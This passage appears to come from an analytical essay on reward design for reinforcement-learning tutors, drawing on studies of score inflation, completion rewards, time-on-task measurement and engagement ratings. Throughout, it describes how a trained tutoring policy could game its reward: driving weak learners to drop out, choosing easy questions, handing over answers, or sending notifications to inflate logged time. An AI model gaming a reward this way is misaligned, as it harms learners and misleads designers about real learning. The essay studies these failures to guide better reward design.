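Dropout can also skew the reward used to train a policy. Suppose one tutor keeps all 100 of its learners, who gain 0.20 on average. Another also starts with 100 but is so demanding that 40 leave, and the 60 who stay gain 0.30 on average. The second tutor gets the higher reward if only learners who took the post-test are counted. But if the learners who left learned nothing, its average gain over everyone who started is only 0.18.

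In the Amazon course, the reward didn't discourage the policy from losing learners. To encourage exploration, the policy received one point immediately for each activity it assigned, then lost those points at the post-test step, when the penalty was also applied. The paper doesn't explain how training treated people who never reached the post-test. If the policy kept the early points, a learner who left after ten activities earned it 10 points, while one who finished could earn it at most 6.8. If training discarded these learners, losing them didn't reduce the reward. The policy doesn't seem to have exploited this, since the completion rate held steady as it learned, and most people who dropped out did so soon after the pre-test. Bassen and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for lost learners in future.

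A simple remedy is to average the gain over everyone who started, counting a missing post-test as no gain. This slightly underrates the tutor when someone leaves because they have already learned what they came for, but it removes most of the advantage of driving weak learners away.

Another way schools have removed weak students from the count is by exempting them from the test. Ho and Polikoff describe a study of Texas high schools in the 1990s, in which some higher-performing schools moved low-performing students into categories exempt from the state tests, such as special education.

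### Which questions, and who picks them

A policy that picks the questions it is rewarded for can raise measured accuracy by picking easy ones, as the fractions tutor did when it spent the whole lesson on review. A natural fix is to give a larger reward for answering hard questions correctly. Zainal Azhar and colleagues tried this with records from a Korean app that prepares people for an English exam. They sorted questions into four levels by how many users got them right. A correct answer earned from 1 point at the easiest level to 4 at the hardest, and a wrong answer lost from 8 points at the easiest to 2 at the hardest.

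This replaces one bias with another. A student who gets 95% of the easiest questions right earns the policy an average of 0.55 points per question. If the same student gets 45% of the hardest questions right, the policy averages 0.7 points per question, so it does better by setting questions that the student usually gets wrong. That may or may not be good teaching. The researchers doubled the penalties to make the rewards follow the bell curve that grades usually follow, not because of any evidence about learning.

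A fixed test that the policy can't alter removes this problem, but the results still depend on who writes the test. The tutor's developers know what it teaches and will probably write questions about that. Evaluations of teaching programmes tend to report larger effects on tests written for the programme than on general tests, and much of the gap arises because general tests include more questions on material the programme didn't cover. Suppose a tutor covers the material behind 12 questions of a 60-question exam and raises students' accuracy on those 12 from 50% to 80%. The gain is 30 percentage points on a test of only those 12 questions and 6 points on the full exam, though the students have learned the same amount.

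A narrow test can be the right choice. A short course on fractions should be judged on fractions, and a general mathematics exam would mostly add noise. But a gain in scores means little unless the developers also describe how closely the test matches the lessons, and a designer can't compare two tutors using gains that each tutor's developers report on their own tests.

Training makes the match closer still, because the policy gradually shifts toward activities that raise the score. In the Amazon course, it came to assign four of the 12 activities much more often than the rest. Bassen and colleagues suggest that course designers might develop more activities like these. The four may be the best introductions to linear algebra or just the best preparation for those six questions, and the reward would be the same either way.

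The hospital's tutor could go wrong like this even if no trainee saw a test patient in advance. If every simulated patient with a blood clot in the lung had recently taken a long flight, the tutor could quickly raise scores by teaching trainees to look for the flight. Trainees would learn a pattern in the simulator and miss the clot in a patient who had been at home all month. The most extreme version is to test a simulated student on the same problem the tutor has just explained.

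### Score inflation in schools

Schools offer decades of evidence about what happens when people have strong reasons to raise a particular score. Score inflation is the part of a score increase that doesn't reflect improvement in what the test is supposed to measure. Researchers usually look for it by comparing a high-stakes test with another test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for.

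Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district. The district used one commercial test, called Test C in the paper, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. Both were ordinary multiple-choice tests, and the district published each school's results as grade equivalents. On this scale, 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, and 0.1 is about a month of school.

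In third-grade mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year the district used Test C. The median fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B and rose to 4.3 by 1990, so the published scores suggested a good recovery. But when the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools in 1990, the median was 3.83, about four months below what schools had scored on the same test four years earlier. After an adjustment to make the two tests' scales comparable, schools' Test C results were about six months below their Test B results.

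Low effort can't explain much of the gap, even though the researchers' test didn't count. Koretz and colleagues gave another group of pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same design, and their scores were within a month of the district's own results. A change in who attended the schools can't explain much of the gap either, at least as far as the researchers could measure it.

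The result on the parallel form matters for anyone planning to check a tutor with held-out questions, meaning questions kept out of its training. Pupils did just as well on new questions as on those in Test B, so they had not simply memorised the answers. What they had learned worked for any test built to the same plan, but much less well for a different test of third-grade mathematics. The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B with other kinds of question, such as open-ended ones. After allowing for its greater difficulty, they found that pupils still scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

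The reading results were less consistent. The median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990, so score inflation can vary a lot between subjects in the same schools.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, calls the evidence thin and objects that the study didn't identify the district or the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality to get access, but the objection is fair because outsiders can't check the details. The pattern has also appeared in named places. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose sharply from 1992 to 1994 while scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes test given to a sample of pupils in every state, fell slightly, according to Education Week (2008). *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* also compares state results with NAEP, and finds considerable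 inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

The most recent comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), uses data from across the country for 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years. It matches 628 two-year changes in state test scores with changes on NAEP for the same state, subject and grade. State scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations on average and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three quarters of the average rise on state tests did not appear on NAEP. Some of the difference could be real learning of material that states require and NAEP doesn't emphasise, and the researchers say their results fit both explanations.

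Ho and Polikoff list several ways teachers raised scores: moving time from untested subjects to tested ones, using lessons for practice tests, and teaching tricks for particular types of question. Some teachers cheated. A study in Chicago estimated from unusual patterns of answers that about 5% of teachers had probably done so. An AI teacher could learn to do any of these things without any dishonest intention, because training reinforces whatever was followed by a higher score.

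### Good grades now, worse grades later

Score inflation concerns two tests of the same material. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, instead examined whether instructors who raise scores in their own course also prepare students for the next one. They studied the US Air Force Academy, which is unusually well suited to the question because it assigns students to instructors at random and requires them to take the follow-on courses. All sections of introductory calculus use the same syllabus and exams. Instructors mark the exams jointly, each taking one question for the whole year group, so an easy marker can't raise their own students' grades, but instructors do see the exam in advance.

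The data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The researchers estimated how much better or worse each calculus instructor's students did than expected, first in calculus and then in the mathematics, science and engineering courses that build on it. Both effects were real but small. An instructor one standard deviation above average raised calculus results by about 5% of a standard deviation, or 0.6% of the points in the course.

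The instructors whose students did best in calculus tended not to be those whose students did best in later courses. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.68. The instructor ranked last for later courses was seventh best for calculus and sixth best in student evaluations. Less experienced instructors and those without a doctorate got better results in calculus, while the students of senior academics did better in later courses.

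The abstract's claim that instructors who raised current grades harmed later ones is stronger than the paper's main statistical model supports. In that model, the covariance between the two effects is negative but not statistically significant, and implies a correlation of only about −0.15. The −0.68 comes from ranking estimates for individual instructors, which are less certain. It is safer to conclude that an instructor's effect on calculus grades gave no reason to expect a good effect on later courses. Even that would be a serious problem for a reward based on the calculus exam.

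Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Newer instructors may have kept closely to the exam material, while experienced ones taught more broadly. The students may also have picked up different study habits.

### What a better test can fix

Despite these problems, test scores are no worse a reward than completion or time-on-task. Learners taking a test must at least do something without help that is somewhat related to the goal, and their scores are still the most direct evidence of learning that most designers can get.

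Pressure to raise scores can also produce real learning. In the Texas study that Ho and Polikoff describe, schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their students' scores on the high-stakes exams. Those students were more likely to enter and finish college, and they earned more at 25. Teaching to a test is harmless if the test covers everything that matters, as Atkinson's German vocabulary test did.

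Even an inflated score carries some information. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so its two-year changes are noisy. In reardon and colleagues' model, the typical error in estimating a state's progress is 0.044 standard deviations using NAEP alone and 0.091 using the state test alone. Combining them, with a correction for the state test's usual bias, reduces the error to 0.026. A designer with a large, biased set of scores and a small, cleaner one could combine them in the same way.

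Tests can be improved in three main ways, and each one answers different objections:

| Problem | New questions in the same style | Same test after a delay | Test written independently, in a different style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners memorised the questions | Solves it | Helps only if they forget the answers | Solves it |
| Teaching fits the test's style and favourite topics | No help | No help | Helps, if the writers work from the goal and not from the lessons |
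| Learners soon forget what they learned | No help | Solves it | No help without a delay |
| Strong learners hit the ceiling | Helps only if harder | No help | Helps only if harder |
| Short tests are noisy | Helps only if longer | No help | Helps only if longer |
| Some learners never take the test | No help | Usually makes it worse | No help |

Carrell and West see their results as support for a proposal by the economists Barlevy and Neal to write entirely new questions for every test, so that teachers can't coach students on old ones. The parallel form of Test B suggests that this wouldn't be enough if the new questions look like the old ones. A tutor's developers have the same problem if they write 200 simulated patients in one style, train on 150 and hold out 50.

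A test also stops being independent once people start working towards it. Test C was a useful check in 1990 because the district had stopped using it in 1986, so schools no longer had a reason to prepare for it. If the hospital commissions a separate set of patients from doctors who have never seen the tutor, it should keep scores on those patients out of the reward.

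## Using completion and speed as the reward

Independent tests are expensive, and some learners never take them. Completion and speed are among the easiest rewards to measure, because a tutor's software already records when a learner finishes something and how long it took. How well they indicate learning depends on what a learner has to do to finish, and a trained policy often has some control over that.

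### What finishing can show

For a trainee doctor, "completion" could mean finishing one simulated patient, a level made up of several patients, or the whole course. It could also mean reaching a mastery criterion, such as three correct diagnoses in a row.

| What the learner finishes | What it can show | How to finish without learning |
|---|---|---|
| A task | They got to the end once, with whatever help the tutor gave | Copy the answer from a hint |
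| A level | They got through several related tasks | Use trial and error |
| A course | They kept going | Click through it, or know the material already |
| A mastery criterion | They recently did well on questions like these | Guess, given enough attempts |

The mastery criterion is the best of these because it requires correct answers, but a learner who can keep trying may meet it by guessing. Suppose a student knows nothing, learns nothing and guesses correctly 30% of the time. The chance of getting three correct answers in a row is about 15% within ten questions and 44% within thirty. *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* (Wan and Beck, 2015) defines mastery as three correct answers in a row and calls this definition fairly weak.

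### Easier tasks, more hints and answer handover

A completion reward encourages a tutor to assign easy exercises and to give away answers. Suppose a tutor has 30 minutes with a student and earns one point for each finished exercise. Easy exercises take two minutes each, and the student finishes 98% of them. Hard exercises would teach more, but they take six minutes each and the student finishes only 70%. A session of easy exercises earns 14.7 points on average, and a session of hard ones earns 3.5. If the tutor gives away the answer to each hard exercise after one minute, the student finishes 30 of them and the tutor earns 30 points.

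Giving more points for hard exercises can make them worth more than easy ones, but it also increases the reward for answer handover, in which the tutor gives the solution or leaves the student only a trivial step. At five points each, a session of hard exercises without help earns 17.5 points, more than a session of easy ones, but a session in which the tutor gives away the answers earns 150.

Training can also push a policy towards giving away answers gradually. Any hint that makes the student more likely to finish raises the reward, so training favours more frequent and more explicit hints. Some of those hints will be good teaching, since stuck students often need them. But the reward is the same whether a hint helps the student understand the exercise or only finish it. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT seems to have only helped students finish.

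A reward for speed has similar weaknesses, because the quickest exercises are short, easy or already solved. Time spent should still reduce the reward, as Atkinson proposed, and Bassen and colleagues' penalty of 0.2 per activity was one way to do this. A designer who treats time as a sign of effort would instead reward more of it. Rewarding speed is reasonable when the learner has to reach a fixed standard that the tutor can't make easier, because finishing sooner then gives the same result in less of the learner's time.

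### Counting only the people who finish

Ignoring people who drop out can inflate a tutor's measured speed as well as its test gains. Judging a whole group by the members who remain is called survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people start a course, and 60 need five hours to finish while 40 need ten. The average is seven hours. If a discouraging first lesson drives away the 40 slower learners, the average among finishers falls to five hours, an apparent improvement of 29%.

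A policy can exploit this without identifying the weaker learners, because a hard or dull opening drives them away more often than stronger ones.

Averaging over everyone who started also works for speed if the designer counts each person who leaves as having taken the maximum time. With a 12-hour limit on the course, the discouraging tutor's average becomes 7.8 hours, which is worse than the 7 hours it would have averaged by keeping everyone. The definition of "started" also matters, because if the count begins at the second lesson, the tutor can still lose people in the first without lowering its reward.

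### Two policies that hit their targets

Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000), in *ADVISOR*, used reinforcement learning to minimise the time students spent on each problem in a tutoring program, and the resulting policy reduced it. The students may have been quicker because the teaching suited them better, or because the policy chose activities that took less time. Time per problem isn't enough to tell which. A better check would be to have students taught with and without the policy solve the same problems on their own afterwards.

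Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used completion as the reward in Refraction, a puzzle game about fractions in which players split laser beams to give each spaceship the right amount of power. Many online players left early, so the researchers trained a policy to choose what new players should see next. The policy chose from seven "concepts", each a set of two to four levels meant to teach one skill, and gave each player up to six of them.

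The policy earned one point for each concept a player completed after the first. The last concept also required completing a test level. The researchers left out the first concept partly because people often quit early for reasons unrelated to the teaching, such as disliking puzzle games. Another reason was that players could get through most levels by trial and error, so completing a single concept was weak evidence of learning. Players who quit still counted, with the points earned up to then, so the policy could not increase its reward by driving them away.

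Mandel and colleagues trained the policy on records of about 11,300 players who had seen the concepts in random order. They then compared four ways of ordering the concepts, testing each on 500 new players. The trained policy's average reward was 32% higher than with a random order or the order chosen by the game's designers, a difference of 0.38 concepts, or about one level. The designers' order did no better than random, although they had playtested it a good deal.

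The policy's treatment of weaker players makes the result harder to interpret. It seems to have used one of two concept orders, depending on how a player did in the introduction. Players who did well went on to a concept about halves, and players who did badly went to one about spatial reasoning, which involves no mathematics. Mandel and colleagues say this pattern is difficult to confirm precisely.

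If that is what happened, it may have been good teaching. Some easier puzzles might keep a player who would have quit at the first fraction playing long enough to learn from the later ones. But the reward counted all concepts equally. The policy earned one point whether a player completed spatial reasoning and halves and then quit, or completed two concepts about fractions. It could therefore raise its reward while some players did less mathematics. The researchers thought it impractical to test people who could leave at any moment, so the experiment shows that players completed more of the game but not that they learned more about fractions.

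### A simulated student who never forgets

Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, put completion and speed into one reward and trained a policy on a simulated student. The student starts at level 0 on every concept. The lesson ends when all the concepts reach level 3, which counts as mastery, or after 100 steps. At each step the policy can teach, quiz or review, and the reward is:

- −1 for every step;
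- +1 for a correct quiz answer;
- −0.20 for a wrong quiz answer;
- +500 when the student has mastered everything.

A fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing took 37.33 steps to reach mastery. The trained policy took 25.25 steps when it had only a summary of the student's progress, and 26.14 when it had the level of each concept. Quizzes were its most common action, at 36.1% in the first version and 38.6% in the second, compared with a third in the fixed cycle, while reviews fell to about 30%. The size of the speed-up is somewhat uncertain, because Hallmark also reports exactly 37.33 steps for a random policy, with no variation between runs, which is odd for random actions.

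Hallmark calls the trained policy "quiz-dominant", a strong term for a quiz share of 36% to 39%. It attributes the preference for quizzes to the immediate point for correct answers. That point does give quizzes an advantage, because it cancels the penalty for the step, while teaching and reviewing each lose a point. But the policy's lessons were shorter, so it set fewer quizzes per lesson than the fixed cycle did, nine or ten instead of about 12. Reviews fell further, from about 12 to eight.

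Training favored finishing quickly much more strongly than quizzing. Each step carried a penalty, and training also discounted rewards by 10% for every step of delay. Just before mastery, one extra step therefore reduced the value of the bonus by about 50 points, while a correct quiz answer was worth one point.

More quizzing may not be a fault. Retrieval practice, or recalling something from memory instead of rereading it, helps people remember, and quizzes are a common way to provide it. A tutor that quizzed students 39% of the time might be teaching very well, depending on when the quizzes come and what students remember later. The percentages don't measure either of these.

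The more serious problem is that the simulated student never forgets, so reviewing old material and spacing out the quizzes have no effect on what it retains. For this student, reaching mastery in 25 steps is better than reaching it in 37, and cutting the reviews was the right choice. A real student taught the same way might forget much of the material within weeks.

Hallmark proposes simulating forgetting, showing the policy how long ago the student last recalled each concept, and adding a delayed bonus for mastery that lasts. The delayed bonus seems essential. If the student could forget but the policy still earned 500 points as soon as every concept reached level 3, its best strategy would be to cram. It could leave the concepts that fade fastest until last, and anything the student forgot the next day would not reduce its reward.

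### Students who game the tutor

The simulated student also can't look for a way around the exercises. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, studied how often real students do this. They observed 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, using mathematics tutoring software for a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. Observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds and recorded what the student was doing, including any rapid series of hint requests or systematic guesses.

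Gaming took up only 3% of the observations, but 24% of the students did it at least once. The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the post-test, compared with 78% for students the observers never saw gaming. Much of that gap comes from prior knowledge, since the eight had averaged only 8% on the pre-test. A fairer comparison is with the 24 students who started about equally low but didn't game, who scored 68%. With only eight students in one group, chance could explain the remaining difference (p = 0.10).

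Chatting about other things was more common than gaming, at 11% of observations, but its correlation with post-test scores was weaker (−0.19, against −0.38) and not statistically significant. A student still has to do the exercise after chatting, but not after gaming the tutor, because gaming completes it.

A reward for completed exercises counts rushing through them without learning as a success, and a reward for speed counts it as a bigger one. Baker and colleagues describe tutors with a criterion that should be stricter, which infers mastery from answers that are right on the first try. But a patient student can still reach the next lesson without learning the last one, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move students on so that they don't fall too far behind the class.

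Some designers have responded by delaying hints or removing the final hint, which contains the answer. Baker and colleagues warn that this could start an arms race with students who game the system and harm the majority, who use hints sensibly.

### Students who get stuck

Researchers call it wheel-spinning when a student keeps practising a skill without mastering it. The usual threshold is ten practice opportunities. Wan and Beck cite earlier estimates that wheel-spinning occurred in 31% of student-skill pairs in one mathematics tutor and 38% in another, ASSISTments. In their own sample of ASSISTments data, the figure was about 20%.

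A completion reward handles these students badly whether or not it penalizes time. If the policy earns points only for mastery, with no penalty for time, it never gains by stopping, because the next few exercises might produce a lucky streak. If it loses a point for every step, a stuck student keeps lowering its score, and it can do better by ending the lesson, switching to something the student already knows or giving away the answers. Hallmark's policy could not have learned to deal with this problem, because successful teaching always moved the simulated student up a level and nothing moved them back down.

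A stuck student may need a different lesson. Wan and Beck found that students with the weakest results on prerequisite skills wheel-spun in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for those with the strongest results. Someone who doesn't understand equivalent fractions will have trouble adding ⅓ and ¼ however many times they try. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because students' results on two randomly chosen skills predicted wheel-spinning about as well as their results on the prerequisites, so the pattern could partly reflect general ability or effort.

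Being stuck may also lead to gaming. *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors* (Rodrigo and Beck, 2014) analysed data from students in the Philippines and concluded that wheel-spinning probably causes gaming. It also linked wheel-spinning to confusion but found no causal link with boredom. This fits Baker and colleagues' finding that none of the eight heaviest gamers scored above 17% on the pre-test. Both studies' evidence on this point is observational, so it can't establish causation. But if Rodrigo and Beck are right, a tutor that blocks hints will leave some students with no way forward, and a completion reward will still give the policy no incentive to go back and teach what they are missing.

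### When completion is a fair target

Completion makes most sense as a reward when dropout is the main obstacle to learning. Suppose only 20% of people finish an online course, finishers gain 0.30 on a test, and those who leave learn nothing. The average gain over everyone who started is 0.06. Doubling the completion rate to 40% would raise the average to 0.08 even if the gain per finisher fell to 0.20. If 90% already finish, getting everyone to finish raises the average only if the gain per finisher falls by less than 10%.

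What the policy can change also matters. In Refraction, it chose only the order of the concepts and which one to leave out. It couldn't make a level easier or show a player the solution, and some concepts had to come before others. Those limits ruled out most of the ways to raise completion without teaching. The policy could still send players to puzzles without mathematics, which the designers could have addressed by rewarding only concepts that involve fractions.

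A language model that tutors in conversation has no such limits unless its developers impose them, because it can give away part of the answer in any message. Completion would also be a poor reward for the hospital's tutor if trainees have to finish the course to keep their jobs, because nearly all of them will finish and a good tutor will get almost the same reward as a bad one.

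## Using time-on-task and engagement as the reward

Even when all trainees have to finish a course, they can differ in how long they work on it and how much effort they make. A designer might therefore reward time-on-task (the time a learner spends working on the material) or some broader sign of engagement. Most people would agree that a higher test score or completion rate is better, other things being equal, but there is no such agreement that more time is better.

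### More time or less

Suppose most trainees spend ten minutes on a simulated patient and one spends twenty. That trainee may be thinking carefully, may be confused, or may have gone to make tea. Another spends three minutes, either because the diagnosis is obvious to them or because they guessed.

How the tutor teaches also affects how long trainees spend on a topic. If a clear explanation gets them through it in 20 minutes and a muddled one takes 35, a reward proportional to minutes spent is 75% higher for the muddled one. Penalising minutes instead would favour the clear explanation, but the tutor would score even better by skipping the topic.

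Atkinson and Bassen and colleagues treated time as a cost. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment*, did much the same by rewarding the free time a learner has left. They simulated a course in which a tutor should help more students pass while taking up as little of their time as possible. At step n of the course, the reward is

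Rₙ = a × gₙ + b × (τₙ / Tₙ),

and the last step adds a bonus, c, if the student passes the course.

Here gₙ is the grade on any test at that step, Tₙ is the time the student started with, and τₙ is the time left after the tutor's sessions. The designer chooses the weights a, b and c. In one example, the final test has a weight of 0.4 and passing is worth 0.6. The fraction τₙ / Tₙ equals 1 when the tutor holds no sessions, so the tutor gives up some reward with each session.

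Jiang and colleagues compared four policies at different values of b, the weight on free time. The policies were never tutoring, always tutoring, a simple rule of tutoring until the student's mastery passes a limit such as 85%, and a policy learned through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average total reward, with the pass rate in brackets.

| Weight on free time | Never tutor | Always tutor | Tutor up to a limit | Trained policy |
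|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.800 (80.8%) | 0.959 (99.9%) | 0.941 (99.6%) | 0.940 (98.6%) |
| 0.02 | 0.994 (80.0%) | 1.017 (99.8%) | 1.067 (99.7%) | 1.067 (97.7%) |
| 0.05 | 1.309 (82.5%) | 1.106 (99.6%) | 1.255 (99.4%) | 1.318 (95.3%) |

At the highest weight, never tutoring earns more reward than always tutoring, even though 17.5% of students fail without tutoring and only 0.4% fail with it. The two policies would earn the same reward at a weight of about 0.023. Not tutoring mostly harms weak students. When Jiang and colleagues simulated a class of only the weakest students, 3.3% passed without tutoring and 94.7% passed with it.

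The trained policy earned the most reward at the highest weight, but about four percentage points fewer of its students passed than under the simple rule. It tended to put off tutoring, because free time earns reward at every step and the bonus for passing comes only at the end. Whether it was the better policy depends on how much free time is worth compared with a failed student, which can't be determined from the simulation. Like Hallmark's simulated student, these students never forget, so the results can't be used to judge retention.

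### How software turns clicks into minutes

A tutor has to estimate time on task before it can reward or penalize it. Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues (2015) explain in *Penetrating the Black Box of Time-on-task Estimation* how researchers do this with Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses. Moodle records when a student does something but not how long it takes, so researchers subtract each timestamp from the next.

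Suppose a trainee opens a simulated patient at 7.00 pm, orders a test at 7.04, opens the result at 7.06 and next logs in at 8.00 the following morning. Subtracting the first time from the last gives 13 hours of study. Capping each gap at 60 minutes reduces that to 66 minutes, and capping it at ten minutes reduces it to 16. If the researcher counts the last action of a session as taking no time, because nobody knows when it ended, the total is six minutes.

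An open browser tab looks the same in the log as careful reading. Logs also record some actions only when they end. For example, Moodle records a forum message when the student submits it, so nobody can separate the time spent writing it from the time spent reading the discussion beforehand.

Idle cut-offs catch long absences but miss short ones. Kovanović and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which 58 people studied on their own for three hours and averaged 35 distractions totalling 25 minutes. That is about 43 seconds each, far too short for a ten-minute cut-off to detect. Ryan Baker had earlier found that 80 seconds was the best single cut-off for detecting off-task behaviour in tutoring software. But a trainee can easily spend three minutes studying an ECG without touching the keyboard, and an 80-second cut-off would count that as off-task.

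*Time-on-Task Estimation with Log-Normal Mixture Model* (Rushkin, 2018) presents a statistical method that allows for differences between users and tests it on data from Harvard's online courses. The method relies only on timestamps, so it can't detect whether someone is thinking about the material.

Kovanović and colleagues tested how much the method of calculating time-on-task matters. They calculated it in 15 ways, using about 167,000 log records from 81 students on a master's course in software engineering. With each method, they used the time students spent on five activities to predict their grades and the quality of their forum messages.

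These times explained between 6% and 28% of the variation in final grades, depending on the method. The apparent effect of reading course materials also changed direction. Under several methods, students who read for longer had slightly higher final grades, with a standardised coefficient of 0.13 that was not statistically significant. Under another, which replaced every gap of more than ten minutes with an estimate from the student's other records, the coefficient was −0.43 and significant. A reward based on these results could therefore encourage or discourage reading, depending on the method.

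Nobody had watched the students, so there was no way to establish which method was right, and none was best for every outcome. Some instability is unsurprising with only 81 students and five related measures of time, but the problem may be more general. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming*, which uses records of individual keystrokes, also suggests that different time measures could explain some contradictory findings.

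Training would add another problem, because a policy can exploit the cut-off for idle time. With a ten-minute cut-off, a trainee who wanders off adds at most ten minutes to the total. But if the tutor can send notifications, one click in reply starts another ten minutes, so a policy rewarded for time could learn to interrupt people whenever they leave.

### Time and achievement

Time would be a poor measure of learning even if it were measured accurately. The psychologist John Carroll proposed in 1963 that learning depends on the time someone spends relative to the time they need. Suppose one student needs four hours to learn a topic and spends four, while another needs ten and spends six. Under Carroll's model, the second student learns less despite working 50% longer. In a class with many such students, time and achievement could be negatively correlated even if every hour of work taught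 something.

Kovanović and colleagues report that research in the 1970s found benefits from giving students more learning time, but that studies defined on-task behaviour differently and got inconsistent results. In *The elusive relationship between time on-task and learning* (2021), Seltman, Almeda and colleagues describe the difficulty as more than a measurement problem.

*Understanding the role of time on task in formative assessment* (2015), which uses data from 2,011 mathematics students, starts from an earlier finding that mastery data from practice tests predicted performance better than time-on-task or clicks did. This is a reason to prefer evidence of what students can do over time spent, even though mastery estimates have their own biases.

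The people who use a product most are self-selected. Suppose the trainees who use a tutor every night would have scored 80% without it, and the rest would have scored 65%. Even if the tutor teaches nothing, the nightly users will score 15 points higher. The bias can also go the other way if struggling trainees use the tutor most. Comparisons by dosage (how much of the tutoring each student took up) have this problem even within a randomised trial.

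A policy trained to increase usage also changes who the heavy users are. It keeps people using the tutor who would otherwise have stopped, perhaps by making lessons easier or more entertaining. Results from people who chose to use the tutor heavily are weak evidence of how much people learn in those extra minutes.

### Students who learn more and feel they learned less

Engagement is broader than time-on-task. Following earlier research, *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides it into learners' feelings, mental effort and visible behaviour. Software can record the behaviour directly, but designers often have to ask learners about the rest, for example with a rating at the end of a lesson. Behaviour can also mislead because students can pretend to engage, which *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* reports is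 a significant problem in classes.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested whether students can tell when they are learning. The researchers randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, while the other had a lecture first and then an active class.

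In the active classes, students tried problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. In the lectures, the instructor solved the same problems while students filled in the answers. Both groups had the same slides and handouts. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test, which a researcher had written without seeing the teaching materials.

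Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated the active classes 0.56 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of how much they felt they had learned and how much they enjoyed the class, so a policy rewarded for those ratings would have chosen the lectures.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this partly to students taking the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning less. In later interviews, students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. A tutor could address that worry without going back to lecturing.

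The students took the test immediately after each class, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later. The active classes may have been less popular partly because the students' usual classes were mostly lectures and the instructors didn't try to persuade them that active learning works.

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, but with the opposite result for how much students felt they had learned. In sessions on high blood pressure and reading ECGs, active learning raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among students with weaker grades, and raised the feeling of learning by 0.56. These students had already worked in teams during their first year, which may be why they liked the active format more, but the experiment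 didn't test that.

Other studies are mixed too. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) found that active workshops were associated with more knowledge and confidence, but not with higher satisfaction. A designer can't correct a satisfaction reward by reversing its sign, because lower ratings sometimes accompany better teaching and sometimes result from a bad lesson.

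### What makes feedback seem helpful

Niousha and colleagues examined what students did with an AI tutor's feedback, using 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. The tutor sent students a message whenever their code failed a test. The study compared two versions of the tutor, which ran in different years. Both used GPT-4, but the newer version had to identify a student's likely misconceptions before writing its feedback.

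A separate language model labeled the feedback for teaching quality, such as whether the message located the mistake and avoided revealing the answer. It also labeled engagement, measured as the share of the message's sentences that influenced the student's next edit and the share of those that the student applied correctly. Students had rated the feedback for about 38% of the submissions, and the researchers tested what predicted a rating of "helpful".

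Both engagement measures predicted whether students called feedback helpful. After allowing for the other measures, students were also more likely to call feedback helpful if it offered guidance, and less likely if it identified their mistake. The paper concludes that perceived helpfulness is more strongly associated with engagement than with teaching quality.

The models' fit gives little support for that conclusion. Pseudo-R² measures how much a model improves on one that ignores all the predictors, with 0 meaning no improvement. It was 0.0047 for the engagement model, 0.0048 for the teaching-quality model and 0.0064 for both together. The engagement model used fewer measures than the teaching-quality model to reach nearly the same fit, but all three models explained very little of why students found a message helpful. A reward that predicted ratings this poorly would give a policy very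 little guidance even if ratings were the goal.

Correctly applied feedback is also a seriously flawed reward. With the older tutor, students correctly applied 67.8% of the feedback they used when a message revealed the answer, compared with 50.9% when it didn't. With the newer tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. Niousha and colleagues suggest that students were copying. A policy trained on this measure would have a clear incentive to reveal answers.

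The study did not measure learning. Students could resubmit as often as they liked, and they took no later test without the tutor. Different students used each version, so some of the differences between the versions may not be due to the feedback.

### Training a tutor partly on engagement

*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) used signs of engagement in its reward. The policy chose among 20 sets of instructions for a language model that tutors Dutch high-school students. One set told the model to be warm and guide the student step by step, and another told it to have the student teach the topic back.

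To calculate the reward, a second language model read the conversation and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about it. Each "yes" added that question's weight to the score. The researchers based the weights on how closely each answer matched experts' ratings of 138 conversations. Some questions concerned the tutor's teaching or the student's accuracy, but others mainly counted activity:

| Question about the student | Weight |
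|---|---|
| Did they explain or correct their mistakes? | 0.436 |
| Did they answer at least two questions? | 0.368 |
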